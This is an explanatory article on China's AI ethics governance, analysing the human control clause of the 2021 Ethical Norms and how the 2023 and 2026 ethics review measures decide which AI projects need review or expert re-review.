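# Human control in China's AI ethics norms and ethics review rules

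## The documents and bodies behind China's AI ethics rules

China governs the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) largely through a pledge and a review procedure. The pledge is the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Ethical Norms), which a national expert committee published in September 2021. It includes a clause keeping AI under human control at all times. The review procedure comes from two later documents. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) (the 2023 Review Measures) have been in force since December 2023 and cover all the sciences. The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) (the 2026 AI Review Measures), which ten bodies published in April 2026, adapt that procedure to AI. Under these rules, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must submit certain AI projects to an ethics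 committee. For a few kinds of project, a panel of outside experts convened by the government then checks the committee's decision.

In an ethics review, people who do not run a project examine it before it starts. The project's leader submits a plan, and a committee of scientists, ethicists and lawyers asks what harm the work could do, whether the likely benefit justifies the risk, and what the team will do if something goes wrong. The committee can approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse it. In medical research, much of the review concerns whether patients and volunteers understood what they agreed to and who will see their data. An AI project may have no volunteers, so its reviewers have to think about people who will encounter the system only after it leaves the laboratory.

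### From medicine to the other sciences

China's health ministry issued provisional measures for the ethical review of biomedical research in 2007, and the ministry's successor issued full measures in 2016. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, medical and research institutions had to set up ethics committees to review informed consent, risk control and privacy. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, links the 2016 measures to a 2015 experiment in which Chinese scientists modified a disease gene in human embryos.

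In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. China already had ethics committees, but someone had forged the experiment's review forms. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, the forgery made the government see that its review system could not cope with risky research. On 24 July 2019 China announced a plan for a national ethics committee, as China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) reported. The Communist Party's top reform commission, which President Xi Jinping heads, approved the plan, according to a report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, date the founding of this National Science and Technology Ethics Commission to October 2019. Caixin Global's *How China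 Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) lists its three subcommittees as life sciences, medicine and AI.

The scandal helps to explain why China had a national commission by 2019, but it explains rather little of what the AI rules contain. It very probably sped up the commission's creation, which followed within a year, and Peng and colleagues describe faster lawmaking afterwards. The idea was older, though. Zhai Xiaomei, a medical ethics adviser to the National Health Commission, told China Daily in 2019 that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee. The AI norms also have a separate origin in a 2017 national AI development plan, which predates the scandal. *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), attributes the spread of review beyond the life sciences to progress in both AI and gene editing.

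### The documents in order

In 2019, an expert group issued the first document in the series, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence. It is a general statement for everyone involved in developing AI.

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee issued the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The preamble presents the norms as a detailed implementation of the 2019 principles. They consist of six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, and are addressed to any person or organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including officials who draft technical standards and customers who buy AI products.

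On 24 December 2021, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), effective 1 January 2022. Article 103 of the revised law gives the national ethics commission a legal basis. It also requires research institutions, universities, enterprises and public institutions to set up an ethics review mechanism and carry out reviews. The article applies to science and technology in general, not specifically to AI.

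The Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions) came out on 20 March 2022. They are a joint instruction from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, to all regions and departments, and China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022) calls them the first national-level guiding document in the field. Most of the later machinery is already there in outline. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), an English translation, contains five principles:

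- advancing human wellbeing
- respecting the right to life
- fairness and justice
- reasonable control of risk
- openness and transparency

The 2022 Opinions place the main responsibility on the organisations that do the research, and require those working in areas such as life sciences, medicine and AI to set up ethics committees. The Opinions also call for a list of activities with high ethical risk, and for outside experts to check the ethics reviews of those activities. During the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, officials were to study legislation on ethics in AI and other fields, and to turn important ethical norms into laws and regulations.

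The 2023 Review Measures supplied a working procedure, which 顾 and colleagues think the earlier documents lacked. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies signed the covering notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), on 7 September. MOST published it on 8 October, and the measures took effect on 1 December. The other signatories include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the education, agriculture and health authorities, and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. The notice is addressed to central ministries and to departments in the provinces and larger cities, but the measures place duties on universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies. An annex lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts (expert re-review), and three of them concern AI.

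MIIT posted a draft of separate rules for AI on 7 August 2025 and invited public comment. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), names eleven issuing bodies. Like the final text, the draft was meant for organisations doing AI research and development. It left the date of entry into force blank and was not binding.

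Ten bodies, led by MIIT, signed the final version, the 2026 AI Review Measures. The culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out after the draft, and the education ministry joined. Compared with 2023, the planning commission, the central bank and the internet regulator are new, and the military body is gone. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the notice, which is addressed mainly to provincial departments, including those for industry, education, health and internet regulation, along with central bank branches and units of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The duties again fall on the universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that do the work.

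Reports give several dates for this document because they refer to different events. The notice is dated 20 March 2026, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) records as the day of adoption. It was published on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press, and the state news agency Xinhua carried MIIT's announcement the next day in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). It is less clear when the rules took effect. Article 37 says they do so on the day of issue, which is 20 March in the full Chinese text in a bulletin of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026). However, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), also from Han Kun, treats 2 April as the date of both publication and entry into force. The wording favours 20 March, which would mean the rules applied for almost two weeks before the public could read them.

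Article 1 of the 2026 AI Review Measures names the Progress Law, the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 Review Measures as its basis. The 2021 Ethical Norms are not on that list. Their vocabulary turns up all the same. Article 3 has seven principles, and the first five are those of the 2022 Opinions. The remaining two, protecting privacy and security and ensuring that AI is controllable and trustworthy, match word for word two headings in the Chinese text of the norms, Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). One of those headings, on controllability and trustworthiness, stands over the human control clause. So the heading passed into the review rules, though the clause beneath it did not come along as a principle. (The 2025 draft had also listed accountability, another heading from the norms, and respect for intellectual property. Both disappeared from the final list.)

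### Ranks of rules, and the meaning of "trial"

China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) describes a hierarchy of Chinese rules with the Constitution at the top. Next come laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, then administrative regulations, which the State Council makes, and then departmental rules, which one or more ministries issue. A large body of normative documents ranks below all of these. They are the notices, opinions and measures through which government bodies set out policy and instruct the offices beneath them. Much of China's AI regulation is at the lower levels of this hierarchy. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes it as a set of departmental rules and normative documents under a few framework laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

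Of the documents on AI ethics, only the Progress Law is a law, and none is an administrative regulation. The 2023 and 2026 measures were both issued as attachments to a numbered notice, the usual form of a normative document. The word "measures" does not determine their rank, since departmental rules often have the same title. Zhang classifies the 2023 Review Measures as a "ministerial rule", which would put them one rank higher. This is weak evidence, because the classification has only three tiers, with none for normative documents, and it puts ethical guidelines from the national commission, an expert body, in the same tier.

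The other two texts fit poorly into this hierarchy. The 2022 Opinions are not legislation, but they carry weight because officials can hardly ignore a joint instruction from the Party centre and the cabinet. The 2021 Ethical Norms come from an expert committee, and CSET notes that they specify no means of enforcement or punishment.

Both sets of review measures have "trial" (试行) in their titles, but they are compulsory and apply in full from the day they take effect. The label means that the issuers expect to revise the text after seeing how it works in practice. Neither set has an expiry date, and the provisional medical measures of 2007, which had no full successor until 2016, suggest that a revision can take years. English-language reports can make the measures sound voluntary. Xinhua calls the 2026 text a "trial guideline", and *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) calls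 it a "pilot guideline". A trial measure also differs from a draft for comment, such as the one of August 2025, and from the pilot programme that Xinhua reported in May 2026, in which selected provinces try out ways of applying the new rules.

### Who does what

The organisation that runs an AI project must ensure that the project is reviewed, normally by its own ethics committee. If it has no committee, or its committee cannot handle the case, it can turn to a service centre, an outside body that reviews AI projects under government supervision.

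Article 29 of the 2026 AI Review Measures divides supervision among government bodies. MOST guides the supervision of science and technology ethics nationwide, and MIIT, together with other departments, leads on AI. Each ministry supervises reviews in its own sector, and each province supervises those in its territory through a department that the provincial government chooses. A company therefore has to find out which department is responsible in its province, because the choice may differ between provinces. MIIT interprets the 2026 measures, and MOST interprets the 2023 Review Measures, which still apply to AI projects where the newer measures leave gaps.

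The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission has an advisory role, and the ministries make the decisions. Under the 2022 Opinions, the commission was to guide and coordinate the whole system and draw up the list of high-risk activities. By 2023, MOST had taken over publishing the list and was to hear the commission's professional and academic advice on important matters. For AI, the 2026 text assigns the list to MIIT and MOST, working with other departments. Zhang places the commission under the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which approved the 2023 Review Measures and has MOST as its office.

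In these documents, strong language on human control does not always come with strong enforcement. The 2021 Ethical Norms have the most sweeping language on human control but no means of enforcing it. The Progress Law is backed by penalties, but its article requiring ethics review does not mention who controls a machine.

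## What the 2021 Ethical Norms promise about human control

Article 3(4) of the 2021 Ethical Norms, the human control clause, is a single sentence in Chinese with five parts. Humans should have ample power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and the right at any time to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system's operation. AI must always remain under human control. The norms don't define these terms, and the clause doesn't identify who must honour each right. The table below is therefore an interpretation based on the other articles. Its last column goes beyond those articles because the norms contain almost no engineering detail.

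| Part of the clause | Who could hold the right | Who would have to honour it | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample power to decide | The person who makes the decision, or the person it affects | Developers, and the organisation using the system | Output that people can reject, and enough time and information to judge it |
| Accepting or refusing a service | Anyone offered the service | The supplier, and the organisation using the system | A notice that AI is involved, and another way to get the service |
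| Leaving an interaction at any time | Anyone dealing directly with the system | The supplier, and the organisation using the system | An exit that is easy to find, and a member of staff to take over |
| Stopping a system at any time | Unclear: a user, an operator, an affected person or a regulator | Whoever runs or hosts the system | A stop control, a rule on who may use it, and a fallback |
| AI always under human control | Humanity, with operators or the state acting for it | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Continuous monitoring, and people able to step in |

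### Whose rights they are

MOST's Chinese text gives all these rights to 人类, meaning humans in general or humankind. Other articles use narrower words. Article 16 protects users (用户), and Article 19 protects the right of "relevant parties" (相关主体) not to use AI. The broader word in the central clause may have been deliberate, but the text is too loosely worded for one noun to be strong evidence.

Some of the rights, such as declining to use a chatbot or ending a conversation with one, make sense only for individuals and not for humankind as a whole. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* likewise read the norms as protection for users, and connected them with Beijing's effort to rein in large technology companies. On that reading, people hold the rights mainly against companies.

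The last part of the clause is hard to apply to individuals, because no single user controls AI as a whole. Someone has to exercise that control for everybody, and in China the state is the obvious candidate. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) discusses a later Chinese framework and describes a fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". The clause doesn't make clear whether the right to stop a system belongs to individuals or to whoever acts for the public.

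The duties are just as broad, since the norms apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. A hospital that buys an AI system is a user, and perhaps its patients are too, while officials who supervise AI count as managing it. So on paper, a person could invoke the clause against a government agency as well as a company. Article 7 partly supports this, since it requires those who manage AI to respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety, and prohibits the improper use of power, but it doesn't include a right to stop an official system.

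Two of the parts are narrower than they look in English. CSET translates the first as "fully autonomous decision-making rights", but the adverb 充分 can also mean "amply" or "sufficiently". A hospital or bank could let software make routine decisions and still argue that its staff had sufficient power to decide. The right to withdraw applies to an interaction (交互). If a bank scores someone's loan application in the background, that person has no interaction to withdraw from and may not know that the system exists.

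### Suspending and terminating

The 2021 Norms give people the right to suspend (中止) an AI system's operation. AGORA's English version, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses "suspend", but CSET's translation uses "terminate". The two Chinese verbs are easy to confuse because the word for terminate, 终止, is also pronounced *zhōngzhǐ* and differs by one character. They have different meanings in Chinese law. Under the Civil Code, a party who suspends performance of a contract must resume once the other side provides adequate security, whereas termination ends the obligation.

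The difference matters most after the system has stopped. A restart would defeat the purpose of a right to terminate, but it wouldn't violate a right to suspend, at least once the reason for the suspension has gone. The norms have no rule about restarting, so an operator could comply with a request to stop and switch the system back on a minute later. Anyone writing an internal policy based on this clause would need to decide who may restart the system and after what checks.

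The Chinese verb also makes it easier to accept that many people hold the right. An organisation might reasonably let many people pause a system, as a factory lets any worker halt a production line. But it would be unlikely to let any one of them shut the system down permanently, because that would destroy the owner's investment and deprive everyone else of the service.

A pause control requires the system to save its work and hand unfinished tasks to someone else. Permanent shutdown also requires the operator to deal with copies of the model, stored data and other software that depends on it. A product with only a pause control could satisfy the Chinese text but fail CSET's version. The clause therefore gives nobody a right to have a dangerous system permanently removed. Other articles come closer to that. Article 15 prohibits selling AI products that fall below quality standards, and Article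 20 prohibits using products that break laws, ethical norms or standards.

AGORA's version requires "meaningful" human control, but the Chinese text has no such adjective. In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" usually implies that a person understands the situation and has a real chance to intervene. Under the Chinese wording, an operator could more easily claim that a formal signature at the end of an automated process counts as control. AGORA also lists the norms as proposed and not yet enacted, although Article 25 put them into effect on publication.

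### Responsibility and the specific norms

The next item in Article 3 is the accountability clause, which makes humans ultimately responsible. It calls for a clear division of responsibility among those involved and a mechanism to hold them to account, and it forbids them to evade investigation. Together, the two clauses suggest the sensible rule that whoever is responsible for a system should be able to stop it. The accountability clause prevents people from shifting responsibility to the machine, but it doesn't specify which human is responsible.

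That gap could hurt the people nearest to the system. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on superintelligence and ethics, 杨庆峰 and colleagues (2026) point out that data providers, developers, platforms, deploying organisations and users can shift responsibility onto one another. They recommend keeping logs and setting out a clear chain of responsibility. They also observe that an interface, its default options and the order of its suggestions can influence what people decide. In their example of automated driving, a very reliable system can make drivers less alert, even though they must be ready to take over. A doctor or driver may therefore formally make the final decision, and take the blame for it, after the system's design has already weakened their judgement.

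The specific norms divide the practical work among four groups. Those who manage AI must monitor and assess its risks and set up an early warning mechanism (Article 8). Researchers must improve transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and make systems more resilient (Article 12). Under the same article, they are to make AI verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy "gradually" (逐步). This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that AI be under human control "always" (始终). It is hard to see how developers can promise that people already control a system at every moment if they have not yet made it predictable or easy to supervise.

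The articles on supply come closest to turning the rights into duties. Article 16 requires suppliers to tell users clearly that a product uses AI, label its functions and limits, and give them a simple, understandable way to choose or leave the AI mode. Article 17 requires them to prepare emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, respond to feedback and guard against systemic failures. They must also be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with laws and regulations.

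Article 17 is the closest counterpart to the right to stop a system in Article 3(4), but it is weaker in two ways. It requires suppliers to assist an intervention, which need not mean a shutdown. It also requires the intervention to follow laws and regulations, a condition that Article 3(4) lacks, so a supplier told to stop a system could ask which law authorizes the demand.

Users also have duties. They should learn the skills for operating and maintaining AI and handling emergencies (Article 22), and report safety flaws to the parties concerned (Article 21). Under Article 19, they must respect other people's right not to use AI. This matters when an organisation uses AI on the public, because the organisation is then the user and the people affected may have no contract with the supplier. Under Article 3(2), providers should offer alternatives where needed, which helps make refusal practical,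 but the sentence concerns vulnerable and special groups. For everyone else, the norms do not guarantee a human alternative, so refusing the AI could mean going without the service.

### A triage system that three people want to stop

A person can have either the right to stop a system or the ability to stop it without having the other. The right requires other people to allow the stop and perhaps help with it, while the ability depends on machinery, passwords and staff. For example, a customer may be entitled to stop a program on a distant server but have no way to do it, and a technician who can disconnect the server may not be authorized to do so.

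Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to read arriving patients' symptoms and vital signs, assign each patient a priority from one to five, and order the queue. Nurses can overrule it. The vendor hosts the software on its own servers.

Suppose a patient with stomach pain gets a low priority and wants the system stopped. The clause gives her a good case for refusing the system or withdrawing from it, and under Article 19 the hospital, as the user, should respect her choice. A nurse would then need to assess her and replace the score. The system would still affect her, because her waiting time would depend on the scores of everyone else in the queue. Read literally, the clause would also let her suspend the system for the whole department, but that would affect every other patient, and Article 3(1) gives priority to the public interest. More plausibly, the clause lets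 her stop the system only from processing her own case.

A doctor has a different complaint. He notices that the system repeatedly gives low priority to older women with heart attacks, and he wants to switch it off for everyone until someone finds the fault. This fits the purpose of the clause, and 杨庆峰 and colleagues argue that medical AI should always remain under the effective supervision of doctors or a clinical team. But the norms give doctors no special status, so the hospital's own rules determine whether he may switch it off. He also needs a control he can reach and enough nurses to sort the patients by hand. If he can only close the program on his own screen, the system will go on ordering the queue.

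The vendor can stop the system most easily but may have the weakest claim to do so. If its engineers find a serious security flaw at night, Article 17 gives them good reason to act quickly. But a remote switch that lets them do so would also let them shut off the system in a busy emergency department over an unpaid bill. Under Article 17, the supplier's role is mainly to help others intervene, which suggests that the vendor should normally warn the hospital and let it decide. An exception for urgent faults would be reasonable, but the norms do not provide one.

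The three may also disagree. The norms don't give priority to either a patient who wants the system off or a doctor who considers it safer than an overworked nurse. Article 24 lets organisations write more specific rules, and this hospital would need some before it switched the system on. Its rules might let any patient ask for a nurse's assessment, let the senior doctor on duty suspend the system for the department, limit the vendor's remote switch to listed emergencies, and require a doctor's approval for any restart. The hospital would also have to rehearse stopping the system, because these rules would be of little use if nobody knew how to run the queue afterwards.

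### From the 2019 principles to the statements of 2026

The right to stop a system was new in 2021. The same expert committee, under a slightly different English name, had issued eight principles two years earlier. The Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), came with a note that the committee had invited suggestions online and consulted experts. The official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019), treats controllability as a quality that developers should keep improving, along with transparency and reliability. It mentions rights to know and to choose, but under the heading of privacy. It contains no right to leave an interaction or stop a system, and no requirement that AI always be under human control.

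The 2021 norms thus turned a technical aim into something people could demand, but they also left out parts of the 2019 principles. The 2019 principles called for a mechanism for revoking permission to use personal data, while the 2021 norms mention only rights such as knowledge and consent. A person who uses the newer right to leave an interaction may therefore still have their data used. The 2019 principles also called for research into the risks of more advanced future AI, while Article 8 of the norms refers only to potential risks in general.

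In October 2023 China addressed other governments with the Global AI Governance Initiative. The foreign ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), repeats the final part of the human control clause word for word. The phrase appears in a passage on testing and grading risks, next to four of the six qualities that Article 12 of the norms asks researchers to achieve. The initiative makes research and development organisations responsible, whereas the 2021 clause did not say who bore the duty. However, it drops the individual's rights to refuse, withdraw and stop. It also adds the interests of states, asking those who supply AI abroad to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws. China (2025) submitted the text again to a United Nations commission on science and technology in November 2025, so the wording was still in diplomatic use two years later.

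The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 is more specific about how humans would keep control. TC260, which writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre released it as non-binding guidance. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that humans keep the final decision. To guard against loss of control, the framework proposes circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it crosses a limit, and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the 2024 version to a declaration and the new one to an instruction manual, with measures such as returning a model to an earlier version.

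China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in governance. The principle was already four years old, and the advance is in the mechanisms, which cover the ability to stop a system. The 2021 clause leaves this out. However, the mechanisms apply at "critical stages" and in "extreme situations", which is narrower than the clause's "always" and "at any time". A one-click control could also belong to the operator alone, in which case the patient in the triage example would gain nothing from it directly.

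On 19 May 2026, TC260 restored some of the individual's protection in its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, a reference document for developers, service providers and users. World Internet Conference (2026) quotes the requirement that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans", and reports that the guidelines call for human judgement, supervision, intervention and correction at key stages. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, includes among service providers' tasks that they should guarantee a right to opt out and establish emergency intervention mechanisms. This allocates duties better than in 2021, although a right to opt out is still weaker than a right to stop the system.

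The ethics action plan that MIIT helped to release in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 seems to focus on matters other than human control. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists ethical governance across the AI life cycle, graded risk control, cooperation along industrial chains and help for developing countries. Neither that summary nor Xinhua's Chinese report, *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026), mentions human control or a right to stop a system, though both mention encouraging companies to clarify the limits of their rights and responsibilities. Short news summaries are weak evidence that China has dropped the idea of human control. At a press conference on 26 August, which The Beijing News (2026) covered, MIIT said it wanted AI that people truly use and control (为人所用、为人所控). It linked this aim to technical work on deepfake detection, model security and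 value alignment, which means making AI systems act on human values.

### Whether the clause can guide or test a project

Supporters of broad principles can cite how later drafters used this one. Its heading became a principle of the 2026 AI Review Measures and a criterion for ethics committees. Xinmin Evening News' *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) describes the criterion in the draft, and Xinhua describes it in the final text. The principle's closing phrase also appeared in China's foreign policy, and TC260 has since recommended stop controls and opt-outs. Broad wording may have helped, because officials could adopt it before they agreed on technical details. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn guidance of this kind into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after the first version of its framework, and some of those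 standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force.

All of this shows documents influencing other documents, and there is less evidence about companies. The security news site Secrss (2025) reported that leading Chinese AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments, which an industry alliance first published in December 2024 and expanded in July 2025 to cover risks from the most advanced AI. The organisers planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. The commitments suggest that companies will accept obligations that no law imposes, but the commitments came more than three years after the norms, and international pressure could explain them equally well.

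Critics point first to missing definitions. A glossary from Tsinghua University, *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. Without an agreed definition, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about whether people still control the same system. 杨庆峰 and colleagues add that ethical principles are not legally binding, and the norms themselves name no penalties. They also warn that trying to build ethics into every stage of a system's life, the stated aim of the 2021 norms, can easily produce "paper compliance" in the form of reports, audit records and checklists.

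The critics are right about the clause as a whole, but some parts are much easier to test than others. A reviewer can count the steps needed to leave an AI service and check whether a person then takes over. To test the right to suspend, the reviewer can ask an authorised member of staff to stop the system without warning, measure how long it continues to act, and see whether it restarts by itself. The reviewer cannot test "ample" power to decide or "always" under human control in this way until someone sets a standard. The Tsinghua glossary offers a possible starting point, since it treats control as the ability to assess something clearly and accurately and to correct its course. For the triage system, that would mean asking whether staff can tell when its priorities are wrong and change them in time, which is a harder test than whether they can switch it off.

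## Deciding which AI projects need ethics review and which count as highly autonomous

The review rules are narrower than the 2021 Ethical Norms and apply mainly to the people who build AI. Sorting a project under these rules takes three questions, in this order:

1. Is it AI research or technology development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks? If not, it needs no ethics review unless another rule requires one.
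2. Are its risks no greater than those of daily life? If so, the ethics committee can use a simplified procedure.
3. Is it on the re-review list? If so, outside experts must check the committee's decision.

A project's leader decides whether it needs ethics review. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Review Measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), the ethics committee writes a method for assessing ethical risk and helps research staff to apply it. If the assessment shows that the project falls under the rules, the leader must apply for review. The committee then chooses the procedure and decides whether the project is on the list. If a leader wrongly concludes that a project poses no ethical risk, the committee may never see it.

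### Which projects fall within the rules

Article 2 of the 2026 AI Review Measures covers AI research, technology development "and other activities" in mainland China that may pose ethical risks. It names five areas of risk: human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment, and sustainable development. It also covers any other scientific or technological activity for which laws or national provisions require an AI ethics review.

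The word "may" sets a low threshold, since a leader doesn't have to think harm is likely. The five areas are broad enough to include most AI that affects people. For example, a model that screens job applicants could affect their dignity, and one that controls traffic lights could affect public order and health. But SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* overstates the scope when it describes a framework for "all" AI activities, since a program that sorts a company's old invoices would probably fall outside it.

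Article 2 of the 2023 Review Measures, by contrast, covers any project that studies people, uses their biological samples or personal data, or uses laboratory animals, whatever the level of risk. Other projects need review only if they may pose an ethical risk, and the areas of risk do not include human dignity. A team that trains a model on personal data therefore needs a review under the 2023 text even if the model is harmless, whereas under the 2026 text the need for review depends on the risk.

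It is unclear which test applies to a harmless AI project that uses personal data. The 2026 text covers reviews that other national provisions require, and the 2023 Review Measures are arguably such a provision. But the 2026 text also defines its own scope and applies the 2023 rules only to matters it doesn't address. A cautious team would apply for review, since the simplified procedure should be fairly quick for a low-risk case.

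*Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, notes that the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media) also require online service providers to set up a system for ethics review. Under the 2023 Review Measures, an international project within their scope must pass the ethics reviews that each partner's country prescribes before it starts.

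It is also unclear which organisations must set up their own ethics committee. The 2023 Review Measures require one if an organisation's research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, but 顾 and colleagues complain that no document says where those areas begin and end. A project within the scope of review needs a review whether or not its organisation must have a committee.

### Systems that an organisation buys but does not develop

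Buying or using AI probably doesn't, by itself, fall under the national rules. The Chinese text of the 2021 Ethical Norms defines using AI to include buying, consuming and operating it, but Article 2 of the 2026 AI Review Measures mentions none of these. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence a Brave New World* (2025) describes the 2025 draft more broadly, as covering AI "research, development and application". The phrase "and other activities" in Article 2 leaves some room for that reading, but Article 2 then refers to "other science and technology activities", which suggests that it covers only scientific or technological work. Buying finished software doesn't normally fit that description.

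In the hospital triage example, the vendor would need a review to develop the system, but the hospital would not need one just to install it. The hospital would need a review if it retrained the system on its own patients' records, which is technology development, or ran a study comparing patients treated with and without it, which is research on people.

This is a large gap for human control. The vendor has to tell its reviewers where and on whom it expects customers to use the system. But the hospital later decides who may suspend the system and how many nurses are on duty to take over, and the national rules don't require anyone to review those decisions.

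Local rules may close the gap. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guide to ethics review, in force since February 2025, that adds the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities needing review. The guide lists the 2021 Ethical Norms as one of its sources and copies their definitions almost word for word, including purchase, consumption and operation. Read literally, it would require an office in Chongqing to get an ethics review before subscribing to a chatbot, and city officials to get one before writing an AI policy.

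The bureau probably did not intend this. The guide tells organisations to assess the risk first and apply only if the assessment shows they need a review, and it describes itself as general guidance. Still, it shows how a local document can bring the norms into review practice. A hospital or company that only buys AI should therefore check the rules in its province or city before concluding that it needs no review.

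### When the simplified procedure applies

Under Article 19 of the 2026 AI Review Measures, a committee may use the simplified procedure in three situations:

- The likelihood and severity of the ethical risks are no higher than those of the routine risks people meet in daily life.
- The team wants to make a small change to an approved plan, and the change doesn't increase the risk relative to the benefit.
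- The committee is carrying out a follow-up review of a project that has not changed significantly.

Under the simplified procedure, the committee's chair assigns at least two members to review the case. The case moves to the general procedure if they reach a negative opinion, have doubts or disagree with each other. The article uses the word "may", so the simplified procedure is optional and the committee can choose the general procedure from the start.

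The 2026 text differs slightly from the 2023 Review Measures, which allowed small changes that did not "affect" the ratio of risk to benefit. Read literally, that excluded changes that made a project safer. The 2026 text excludes only changes that increase the ratio. It also omits the 2023 provision that counted risks equivalent to those of a health check-up as minimal.

The risks of daily life are an awkward standard for judging AI. In a medical study, reviewers can ask whether a blood test is more dangerous for a volunteer than an ordinary day. An AI product that poses a tiny risk to each user may still harm many people if millions use it, but Article 19 refers only to how likely and how severe the risks are. Some daily risks are also serious, so a developer of driverless taxis could argue that a car as safe as an average human driver adds nothing to the risks of an ordinary journey.

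The re-review list should defeat that argument. Under the 2023 Review Measures, it covers emerging activities that may create significant ethical risks, so an applicant can hardly claim at the first review that a listed project's risks are routine. A committee should therefore check the list before choosing the simplified procedure. Neither set of measures stops the committee from using that procedure later for a small change to a listed project or a routine follow-up.

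### The three AI entries on the re-review list

The annex to the 2026 AI Review Measures lists the development of three kinds of system:

- human-machine fusion systems with strong effects on people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
- algorithm models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems, for uses that carry safety or personal health risks

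The Chinese wording is the same as in the AI entries of the 2023 list, which 顾 and colleagues reproduce, but English translations can make it look different. In Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the fusion systems have a "significant impact", while CSET's translation of the 2023 list has "strong". CSET also joins the two abilities in the public opinion entry with "or", although the Chinese 和 normally means "and". A developer could therefore argue that a system needs both abilities to be on the list, but it is hard to imagine a system that could mobilise public opinion without influencing what people think.

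The ministries can adjust the list as needed, but they left the AI entries unchanged from September 2023 to April 2026, while AI agents came into wide use. They may have thought the wording was broad enough to cover new systems, or they may simply have copied the earlier wording.

All three entries cover development (研发), so an organisation that only buys and runs a listed system does not trigger expert re-review. The 2023 list also has four entries outside AI, one of which covers clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illnesses. A team that builds AI to interpret signals from such implants should therefore check both lists.

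The term "human-machine fusion" has no definition either. A powered artificial limb that responds to nerve signals seems to fit. A companion chatbot is harder to classify, because it may strongly affect a person's emotions without being fused with them in the ordinary sense. Xinhua reported in May 2026 that emotional dependence was one of the growing risks that prompted the pilot programme for ethics review. This is a reason for a committee to read the entry broadly.

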